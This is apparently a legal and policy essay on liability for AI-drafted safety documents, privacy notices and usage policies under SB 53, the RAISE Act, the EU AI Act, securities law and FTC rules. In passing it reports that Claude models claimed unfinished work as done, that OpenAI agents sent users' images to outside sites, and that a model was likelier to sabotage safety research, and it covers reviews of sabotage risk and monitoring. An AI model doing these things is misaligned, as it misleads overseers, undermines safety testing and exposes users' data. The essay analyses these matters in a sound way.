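SB 53 treats reports of fact differently from promises. It bans a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. For large developers the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. (Smaller frontier developers are subject to the main ban, but the penalty section covers only large ones.)

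The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances". An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exception among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The manager in the opening example probably acted in good faith, but the exception also requires that it was reasonable to publish the sentence without checking it. No court seems to have ruled on this, and the company would have some decent arguments. Managers routinely rely on text that other people wrote, and nobody can personally verify 2,000 statements. The test was on the schedule, and the drafting model was usually right.

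The arguments against the developer are stronger. The sentence concerned mass casualties, and someone could have checked it by opening one log. The developer may also have published evidence that its model's reports can be wrong, as Anthropic did in June when it disclosed that Claude sometimes reports unfinished work as done. A company that published such a finding in one system card would struggle to argue that it had no reason to check the next one. An entirely unchecked AI draft about catastrophic risk should therefore fail the test of reasonableness.

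The case is harder if the developer checks only part of the draft. If reviewers pick 200 of the 2,000 statements at random, they have a 90% chance of missing any particular false one. A court might call that reasonable for minor details. But a developer could compare the tests listed in the card with those in its logs, which would take perhaps an afternoon and would catch exactly this error. If it had done that and the log had wrongly recorded the test as complete, the exception would very likely apply.

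A developer can also stop acting in good faith after publication if it learns that a claim is false and doesn't correct it. Anthropic took 16 days to correct the overstated misalignment rating in its June system card, and the delay probably did no harm. But if a company learned that a biological test it had reported never took place, and left the claim online for 16 days, it could hardly say that it still believed the claim.

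An investigator would need evidence of who knew what, and SB 53 does little to preserve it. A developer that redacts a document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the law does not require it to keep earlier drafts or a record of which passages a model wrote. The best witness might be the researcher who knew that the test had not been run. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing the most serious risks when they tell the attorney general that they reasonably believe their company has violated the law.

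The maximum penalty may be too small to change how a company reviews its documents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough check costs $100,000 in staff time and that an unchecked false statement has a 5% chance of leading to the full $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is then

0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000

or half the cost of the check. The opening example might produce several violations, including the false statement, the broken promise and a defective transparency report, but even three full penalties would come to 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Bad publicity and other lawsuits probably deter companies more.

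The exception protects a company only from SB 53's own ban and leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact. Under California's unfair competition law, a court can find a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead the public, whatever the company intended. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against consumer deception.

### New York from January 2027

The answers should be much the same under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so a developer that published the opening example today would face no penalty under it. Once it takes effect, large frontier developers will have to implement, publish and follow frameworks, according to Davis Polk. The Act caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends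 the RAISE Act*.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align New York's act with California's law. From January, a broken promise to run the biological test should therefore count against the company, regardless of who or what drafted it. Whether the company is liable for the false sentence depends on the exact standard for false statements. Under a ban on "knowingly" false statements, the careless manager's company would not be liable, but under a ban with California's exception, it would have to show that it reasonably relied on the draft.

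New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the department might be able to address AI drafting without a new law. The department already requires banks and insurers to file a yearly statement on their compliance with its cybersecurity rules, signed by the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer. A similar requirement for safety documents would give the manager in the example a stronger reason to open the log.

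### Negligence under the EU AI Act

In the EU, a developer can be fined for breaking the rules through carelessness. Article 53 of the AI Act requires most companies that provide general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, including how they tested a model and what they found, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, including with documented attack tests, to assess and reduce severe risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models against theft.

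The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on each of these powerful models, explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable and documenting their evaluations. The report should include random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This would help in the opening example. A test that nobody ran has no outputs, so whoever collected the samples would probably notice the missing test before the AI Office did.

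If the false sentence reached the AI Office, the Commission could fine the company for supplying incorrect information in response to a formal request. It could also fine the company for breaching Article 55 if the missing test left its evaluation inadequate. The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". The company would argue that its review process was sound and had missed a single error. That argument would be weak if a manager had signed without checking.

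The manager's ignorance probably wouldn't protect the company either. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can be at fault even if its management knew nothing of the violation. Courts may well apply the same reasoning to the AI Act. AI drafting would then do little to obscure the company's liability, because the EU could fine the company without establishing who knew that the test was missing.

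The possible fines are also much larger. The maximum is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million.

One error can easily cause trouble in both California and the EU. OpenAI uses the same framework for California and as its public summary for the EU, and it treats California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report as the same document. For models subject to the AI Act, it has promised to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Discovering that a key test never took place should qualify. OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, but it will consider an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model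 within a month. A less obvious error could therefore go uncorrected at that review because the next launch was close.

### Safety statements that reach investors

Knowledge matters most in US securities fraud. Rule 10b-5 bans materially false statements in connection with buying or selling shares, including shares in private companies. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that investors suing under the rule must prove scienter, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Most lower courts also accept recklessness, but ordinary carelessness isn't enough.

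In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and over whether to publish it, which largely settles whether it matters who drafted the statement. The Court compared the drafter to a speechwriter, whose words belong to the person who delivers the speech. By that reasoning, a company that publishes an AI draft has made every statement in it.

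Scienter is harder to establish. The manager in the example was careless but didn't mean to deceive anyone. The researcher knew that the test had not run but may never have seen the draft. Some courts look only at the state of mind of the people who made or approved the statement, and would probably find no fraud here. Other courts are a little more flexible. In *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008), a federal appeals court imagined General Motors announcing sales of a million SUVs when the true number was zero. It reasoned that somebody senior must have known, so a court could infer fraud without naming the person. That inference would be harder to draw from one missing test among hundreds, because the error is far less glaring.

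AI drafting may therefore help the company in this case. If the researcher had written the paragraph, the false claim would have come from someone who knew the facts, and investors would have had a much easier case. When the model writes it, the person who knows the facts is not the person making the statement. But a court can treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as recklessness, so the company would be at much greater risk if the manager knew that the model often reported tests that never ran and chose not to check.

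If an AI reviewer questions a claim that later proves false, the written warning makes it hard for the developer to say that nothing had alerted it. Claude Mythos Preview left such a warning when it advised staff to recheck a claim in the Opus 4.8 card, though there is no sign that the claim was false. A developer that asks a model to review its safety documents needs someone to read every objection and record what the company did about it.

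When a company offers shares to the public, it files a registration statement, called an S-1 for most American companies, and Section 11 of the Securities Act covers false statements in it. If the claim about the biological test appeared there and was important to investors, people who bought the shares and lost money could sue the company without showing that anyone knew the claim was false. Directors and the executives who signed the filing could defend themselves by proving that they had investigated reasonably and believed the statement. The manager's conduct would fail that test. Directors and executives can sometimes rely on a named expert, such as an auditor, but the expert must consent in writing, which a language model can't do.

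Judgements such as "we consider the risk low" can also have legal consequences. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a statement of opinion can be false under Section 11 of the Securities Act if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion. It can also mislead by leaving out facts about how the speaker reached it. If a model chose "low" and nobody at the company had formed a view, investors could argue that the statement was false. If a manager believed the risk was low but had no test to support that belief, they could argue that the statement was misleading because it omitted this.

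These rules now matter for Anthropic, which filed an S-1 in October 2026. In it, the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The website The State of AI argues that such warnings used to carry little risk for Anthropic and were even good for its brand, but that the company can be held legally liable for what it says in a prospectus.

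Companies include risk warnings partly to protect themselves, but a standard warning can mislead. US courts have allowed claims against companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. A model asked for typical risk language might write that the company's tests "may not cover every danger". That sentence would be true of any developer, but it could mislead investors if staff knew they had skipped the main biological test.

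In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) joked that S-1 filings are mostly repetitive boilerplate "ripe for Claudeslop no one will read". The joke isn't evidence that Claude wrote any of Anthropic's filing. More seriously, Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic for playing down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

In a different kind of case, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in November under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's amended S-1, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The groups quote the warning as an admission of danger and don't need to show that it was false. If a developer drafts its system cards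 with AI and leaves its investor filings to lawyers, plaintiffs will probably compare the two.

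## Do privacy notices and usage policies still work as promises?

A privacy notice has to describe what one particular company does with personal data. Language models are trained on thousands of similar notices. A model that lacks the company's information can easily fill the gap with what companies usually say, and the result will read like a normal notice.

In an invented example, an AI company asks a model to draft its privacy notice from last year's notice, a product description and the settings of its main database. The model writes, "When you delete a conversation, we remove it from our systems within 30 days." Thirty days is a familiar figure, and the main database does work that way. But nobody gave the model the settings used by the company's safety team, which copies every conversation its filters flag and keeps the copy for two years after the user deletes the original.

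Suppose users delete a million conversations a month, of which the filters have flagged 2%. The company keeps each flagged conversation for 23 months longer than it promised. Once the system has run for two years, the company therefore holds

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 23 = 460,000

conversations that it has told people it removed.

Checking the sentence against the draft's sources wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the database settings support the stated retention period. The mistake is in "our systems", which includes storage that the sources don't describe. To find it, someone has to ask every team that stores conversations how long it keeps them. A lawyer reviewing the model's draft has less reason to ask, because the draft already gives a number.

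### What notice generators get wrong

Companies used software to write privacy notices before they had capable language models. *Interactive GDPR-Compliant Privacy Policy Generation for Software Applications* (Sangaroonsilp, Dam and colleagues, 2024) describes PPGen, a generator that follows fixed rules. The researchers took 1,081 clauses from the privacy policies of ten online learning services, such as Coursera and Udemy, and sorted them into 56 categories based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They merged duplicates and replaced details like company names with blanks. PPGen asks a software developer a series of questions, selects the clauses that match the answers, and fills in the blanks.

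In a 2024 comparison of readability, completeness and coverage, PPGen produced a more complete notice than three online generators and a generative AI tool. Current models would probably do much better, but a notice can score well on all three measures and still be false if the person answering the questions gets one wrong. A stronger model would also lack information about the safety team's copies unless somebody provided it or gave the model access to the settings.

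Sangaroonsilp and colleagues also describe an earlier study of ten automatic generators, some of which produced statements that went beyond what the user had entered, so this problem is not new. But a reviewer can learn to look for an extra claim that a template repeats in every notice, whereas a language model can put one in a different place each time.

Other researchers built a system that analysed the code of Android apps to see how they handled personal data, then wrote the notice from that analysis. This method can detect a data flow that the developer forgot to mention, but not a retention period set in a separate storage system or what a business partner does with the data after receiving it. An AI company would need both methods, plus a drafter that leaves a visible blank when it has no answer.

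### Frequent changes and vague wording

Keeping these notices accurate takes continual work. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 11 language model providers and collected 74 versions of privacy policies. These came from only nine of the providers because the researchers left out the companywide policies of Google and Meta. The last column of the table below divides the period by the number of revisions.

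| Provider | Versions | Period | Average length in words | Average months between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | Feb 2021 to Jun 2025 | 2,797 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 13 | Feb 2023 to May 2025 | 3,768 | 2.3 |
| Mistral | 12 | Sep 2023 to May 2025 | 2,462 | 1.8 |
| xAI | 9 | Nov 2023 to Jul 2025 | 5,646 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | Nov 2023 to Jul 2025 | 3,625 | 3.3 |

The researchers counted 3,463 sentences that providers had added, deleted or changed between versions, an average of more than 50 per revision. Most were additions. Providers often revised their policies when they launched products. They also responded to regulators, though usually after a delay.

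AI could help keep privacy notices accurate. A model that compares every product announcement with the current notice could spot a missing data type within minutes, and someone could then find out what the product really collects. It would be a mistake to have the same model write the new sentence from the announcement alone, because announcements seldom include retention periods.

Tao and colleagues also found that providers reuse each other's clauses with small changes. Training a model on these notices therefore exposes it to nearly identical clauses under several companies' names, whether or not they were true of every company. The reuse isn't evidence of AI drafting, since lawyers have long borrowed clauses.

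The policies are about 54% longer than those for traditional software, require college-level reading ability, and are "highly vague". The researchers measured vagueness by counting words from a published list of obfuscating adjectives and adverbs. The measure is useful, but it doesn't show whether a sentence is true. In the example, the policy is false even though "within 30 days" sounds precise. The phrase "for as long as we need it" would be true of almost any company and tells the user almost nothing. A company worried about errors in AI drafts can reduce its own risk by asking for more vague sentences like that. Tao and colleagues found that some providers had replaced references to specific regulations with broader phrases, which also makes it harder to hold providers to their policies.

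### The US test for deception

A company that publishes the 30-day sentence in the United States can't excuse itself by blaming the model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out three conditions:

1. There is a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as doctors, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
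3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

The 30-day sentence meets all three conditions. It is false, a reasonable user would believe it, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. None of the conditions requires intent, so it doesn't matter that a model wrote the sentence or that nobody who approved it knew about the safety team's copies. California's SB 53, by contrast, excuses a reasonable mistake made in good faith.

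The FTC also considers advertising deceptive if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it, because an objective claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it. The agency's guidance on its Cambridge Analytica case extends this to promises about personal data. Cambridge Analytica had told users of a Facebook app that it would not download their names. The FTC found the promise false and reminded other companies that such promises must be truthful and "supported by appropriate substantiation".

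Suppose a model writes that the company encrypts all stored conversations, nobody checks, and the claim happens to be true. By the FTC's reasoning, the company may still have misled people by implying that it had grounds for the claim, although the FTC is unlikely to pursue a company over a true statement.

A related risk is that an AI-written summary may mislead users even when the full notice is accurate. Under the 1983 statement, accurate text further down may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If a summary at the top promises deletion within 30 days and the safety exception appears in paragraph 40, the company may have deceived its users.

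Correcting the notice may not be enough. In a January 2024 post, FTC staff warned AI companies against keeping or using consumers' data for other purposes without clear notice and express consent, for instance by quietly changing a privacy policy. In the example, users had deleted their conversations under the old promise. The company might therefore have to delete the 460,000 copies or ask their owners for permission to keep them, and the safety team could lose evidence of misuse because of one badly drafted sentence. (The post is staff guidance and does not have the force of law.)

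Enforcement has become harder in one respect. In March 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against Intuit over advertisements for "free" tax software, because the agency had brought the case before its own administrative judge (Fifth Circuit, 2026). According to Covington's *Fifth Circuit Holds That the FTC Cannot Use Administrative Adjudication* (2026), the FTC must bring deceptive advertising claims in federal court. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a false sentence in a privacy notice that isn't part of an advertisement.

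### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand is more than 50 pages long. The FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and documents detailing the companies' privacy policies.

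On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies have received such demands, but the agency has not named them. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC".

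The FTC has not announced any finding against either company, and the reported demands don't cover who or what wrote the documents. But if the FTC found a privacy claim to be false, it would want to know what the company had relied on to make it. The company could at least answer that question if it had kept the model's source material and the reviewer's notes.

An incident at OpenAI shows how a privacy notice can become inaccurate without anyone editing it. According to Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had sent data from internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The data included 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. Those users had not opted out of model training, but that is hardly consent for an agent to post their pictures on an image-hosting site. Privacy notices normally list the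 recipients a company has planned for, such as cloud providers. No drafter, human or AI, could have found this recipient in the company's records beforehand.

### How far *Moffatt v. Air Canada* reaches

Customers can also try to enforce a company's text themselves. The best-known case involving automated text is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied for a refund and didn't get one.

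Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its site, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

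A company's responsibility for an AI-drafted privacy notice is easier to establish than Air Canada's responsibility for its chatbot. The tribunal assumed that a company is responsible for the static pages on its website, and a published notice is one of those. The company can also read the notice before publishing it, but it has no such chance with a chatbot's reply. Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

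The decision still does little for someone who relies on a false retention period. Moffatt won because Air Canada had been negligent, so a company that had taken reasonable care over its draft might not be liable. Moffatt also had to prove reliance on the chatbot's answer and a financial loss, and could do so with a screenshot and the ticket prices. Few users could show that they had read the retention clause, let alone that it cost them money. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 users of conversational agents, many of whom had mistaken expectations about deletion requests or opting out of training. The FTC, by contrast, needs to show only that a claim is likely to mislead.

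The tribunal is also not a court, as Business Law Today points out, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. The airline relied on contract terms without producing them and gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. A better-prepared company might do better with the same facts.

### Meta's automated privacy reviews

People who draft a privacy notice need to know what the company's products do, and large companies learn much of this from internal privacy reviews. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that humans had until recently done almost all of these reviews at Meta. According to internal documents that NPR obtained, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

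Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team verifies that it has met the requirements. NPR also reported that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Heise's *Internal documents* reports that Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people would still handle complex cases. The article dates the start of the rollout to April and May 2025. According to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*, Meta added that EU products would follow a separate process and that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, discussed the changes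 publicly in June 2025. IAPP's *Meta's risk evolution* (2025) notes that the updated process covers more kinds of risk than before.

Both accounts can be true if about 90% of Meta's product changes are low-risk. But the changes that NPR lists include critical updates to Meta's algorithms and new safety features, which many people would not call low-risk. It therefore matters who or what applies that label, because a wrong answer in the questionnaire could keep a risky change from reaching human reviewers.

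Meta could test its claim by having people repeat a random sample of the automated reviews. If they repeated 300 and found no serious mistakes, Meta could be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious mistakes was below 3/300, or 1%. That would be reassuring, but it could still mean up to about 100 bad approvals in every 10,000.

A 2012 agreement with the FTC also legally requires Meta to carry out these reviews of its products' privacy risks, according to *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments* (Ha, 2025). A regulator that has ordered a company to carry out reviews can ask whether a proper review took place even if the product harmed nobody, and the internal record is the main evidence. The FTC has already brought a $5 billion action against Facebook, as Meta was then called, for violating an order.

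The record of a human review names someone investigators can question. For an automated review, investigators would need the team's answers, the version of the AI system, its decision and the evidence that the team met the requirements. Without the answers, they couldn't tell whether the AI misjudged the product or the team misdescribed it. If the answers were wrong and Meta's privacy notice drew on them too, the notice would match the review, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the error.

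### Usage policies and the people who apply them

Unclear wording in a usage policy harms customers more directly. Suppose an AI company forbids "personalised medical advice without review by a qualified professional". A start-up builds an app that explains blood test results. A doctor has approved its message templates, but nobody reviews the individual messages. The start-up thinks it has complied. An enforcement employee thinks a professional must review each message and suspends the app, while a colleague lets a nearly identical app continue.

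Inconsistent terms make this worse. If the policy requires a "qualified professional" in one section and a "licensed professional" in another, the start-up can't tell whether a nutritionist without a licence meets the requirement. A model asked for readable prose may vary its terms to avoid repetition, but lawyers tend to assume that different words mean different things. The company can prevent this by giving the drafter a list of defined terms and using ordinary software to find departures from it.

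When a model applies the policy, it may apply one reading of "review" to every customer. That is fairer than having two employees use different readings, but a wrong reading harms every affected customer. OpenAI's early method of having GPT-4 label test examples can expose gaps in the wording. It works less well when the same model drafted the rule, since the model may miss ambiguities in its own wording.

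A better test gives the same cases to customers, enforcement staff and the model. Simple agreement rates flatter the result, because most requests are obviously fine. Suppose an employee and a model each judge 100 requests, each allows 90, and they agree on 90. They would agree on about 82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

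where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For comparison, two of Tao's team reached 0.92 when they sorted policy edits into categories. In the invented test, the model blocks only five of the ten requests that the employee would block. The company should rewrite the rule using the ten disputed requests, and could publish some of them as examples so that the start-up knows whether approved templates count as review.

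## What can auditors and readers check?

Developers usually don't state in a system card whether a model drafted it. EU law now requires a label on some AI-generated text, and the rule probably covers system cards. But the law exempts text that people have reviewed, which should include most cards that careful developers publish.

### The EU labelling rule and its exemption

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act applies to organisations that use an AI system in their work, including developers that draft documents with their own models. They must disclose AI involvement when they publish AI-generated or AI-altered text "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". A public system card seems to meet all of these terms as the European Commission (2026) explained them in its July guidelines. A large, open-ended group of people can read it, and it conveys facts and opinions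 about public security, consumer safety and scientific developments, which the Commission lists as public-interest subjects.

The Commission's examples don't include a system card. The closest example is a corporate report with investor information on a listed company's website, and the rule covers such reports. The rule doesn't cover product descriptions unless they make claims about matters such as health or consumer safety, which system cards do on nearly every page. It also doesn't cover internal documents, so it wouldn't apply to the unpublished Safeguards Report behind OpenAI's launch of dots. A privacy notice is harder to classify because it concerns a fundamental right but mostly addresses the company's own users.

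The exemption applies when people have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission defines review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, including at least fact-checking. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval isn't enough. One of its examples of exempt text is an AI-generated sustainability report that compliance staff have reviewed. A system card drafted entirely by a model would probably be exempt too if safety researchers had read and fact-checked it and the developer held editorial responsibility for it.

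The rule would therefore have little effect. It would require labels mainly on cards that nobody had properly checked, and a company that publishes an unchecked card is unlikely to say so. If a card has no label, the reader can't tell whether people wrote it, people reviewed an AI draft, or the company broke the rule.

The exemption has limits. A manager who signs an AI-drafted card without opening the test logs has probably not reviewed it in the Commission's sense, so the company should have labelled it. A substantive AI edit after sign-off also cancels the exemption. If a model shortens the executive summary after staff approve the card, somebody has to review the summary again or the company has to label it. The Commission also expects the company to publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility, though a job title or the company's own name will do.

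The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Article 50 separately requires providers of AI systems to put machine-readable marks in their output. The law firm Reed Smith notes that providers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply, so both duties should now be in force. The guidelines and the accompanying code of practice on labelling are formally voluntary but important in practice, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

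### Why detecting AI text is a poor substitute

A reader might run an unlabelled system card through an AI-text detector. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial detector that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). In the company's own tests, it wrongly flagged 0.02% of English academic writing and 0.01% of biomedical papers. However, Masrour and colleagues warn that false positives are more common in lists, technical manuals, tables of contents, reference sections, templated text and dense equations. System cards contain many of these and are usually PDFs, which the company advises against using when another format is available.

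The company's figures don't entirely fit its warning. On 11,652 samples of Amazon Web Services documentation, the false positive rate was also 0.01%, or about one sample. The detector may work well on technical writing, or the samples may resemble text it was trained on. There is no figure for system cards.

This missing figure matters a lot. Suppose that people wrote an entire card and a reader splits it into 600 passages. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the expected number of false flags is

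600 × 0.0001 = 0.06

so a single flag would be fairly strong evidence of AI drafting. At a rate of 1%, the reader should expect six false flags, and one flag would mean nothing.

A detector can also miss AI text. The company improved this version, released in May, to recognise Claude 4.7 and GPT-5.4, but developers can draft with newer models, including ones they haven't released. Scores between 0.25 and 0.75 mean the text is lightly or moderately "AI-assisted". An AI draft that a researcher has edited is likely to score in this range, but the score doesn't show whether the researcher checked the facts.

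Watermarks could help auditors and readers identify AI-written text. ContentGrip's *The EU AI Act made your agency’s AI review process* reports that Anthropic puts machine-readable watermarks in text from newer Claude models. But heavy editing may weaken a watermark, and a developer controls the tools its own staff use. Article 50 of the EU AI Act also exempts tools that assist with standard editing, according to Search Engine Journal, so a model that changes a few crucial words may leave no mark.

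Even a perfect detector of AI-written text couldn't establish whether a claim is true. If a researcher wrote that a model had performed poorly on a test that was never run, the detector would correctly classify the sentence as human-written. Detectors are useful for choosing which passages to check first, but readers need the underlying evidence to check them.

### What outsiders found in the public text

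Simula analyzed the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 using only public documents. It found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or private evaluation methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. At the time, customers couldn't run the models at all, because Anthropic had shut them down to comply with a US export control directive.

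Simula also criticised a background safeguard that reduces the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This makes replication harder still, because an outsider who gets a lower score than Anthropic can't tell whether the published score was too high or the safeguard was active.

The criticism most relevant to drafting is that the card gives unfavorable findings too little emphasis. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test it. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling users at risk of self-harm. Anthropic reported all of this in the card, but inconspicuously, under a reassuring headline. Simula considers this the clearest sign that the card makes the model look better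 than the evidence does.

Nothing suggests that AI wrote the headline. But checking such a card statement by statement would not reveal the problem, because the individual results are included and may all be correct. Readers can find this kind of problem only by comparing the summary with the results further down, which takes patience but no inside access. Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about comparisons with other models and about test questions in the training data.

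Outsiders can also show how they reached a verdict, so that anyone who disagrees can check the source and dispute it. When Stanford CRFM scored Anthropic's disclosures, it usually gave the relevant passage, a link and a reason for each score. For example, Anthropic had written that it used several methods to clean its data, "including" removing duplicates and classifying the data. The graders gave this a zero, partly because readers could not tell from the word "including" whether the list was complete.

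A more general method comes from Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*. Samadi rates a claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories, such as how the developer tested a capability and what risk remains after safeguards. The categories have weights that add up to 100, and the total score is

score = sum of (weight × rating ÷ 4)

Safeguards and remaining risk have the highest weight, at 18. A document with full marks in every other category and a zero for safeguards would still score 82. That looks like a good result, so readers should look at the separate ratings before the total. Samadi also rates confidence in the evidence separately from the score, as high, medium or low, because a document can explain its claims carefully while leaving out the evidence for them.

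### What METR's access changed

METR has seen some of the withheld evidence. In March, it reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, and found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). In May, METR (2026) was more critical of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. Even with additional non-public material, METR did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

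*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is the October review of that section of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

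After seeing examples missing from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Access to these examples did not change the risk rating, but it changed the reason for it. The reason matters because a risk that is low only because models are limited will rise as they improve, whereas good monitoring might keep it low for longer.

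Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. Five days before the review was published, Anthropic had announced that, for future work, it would give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors and would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, as the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

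A second review, in November, shows even more clearly what a public summary can leave out. Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it was before AI sped it up. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the August report put the company below that threshold, though Anthropic said it was "less confident" in this assessment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

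In the more detailed private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But it also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

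Anthropic's public sentence was defensible because its central estimate was below two, and the sentence would have passed a faithfulness check against that estimate. But anyone deciding whether to worry about a threshold of two would want to know that the estimate was almost two and that the company thought the true figure might be above it. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody has suggested that a model drafted the sentence, but a model could drop this kind of qualifier when condensing an internal report for the public.

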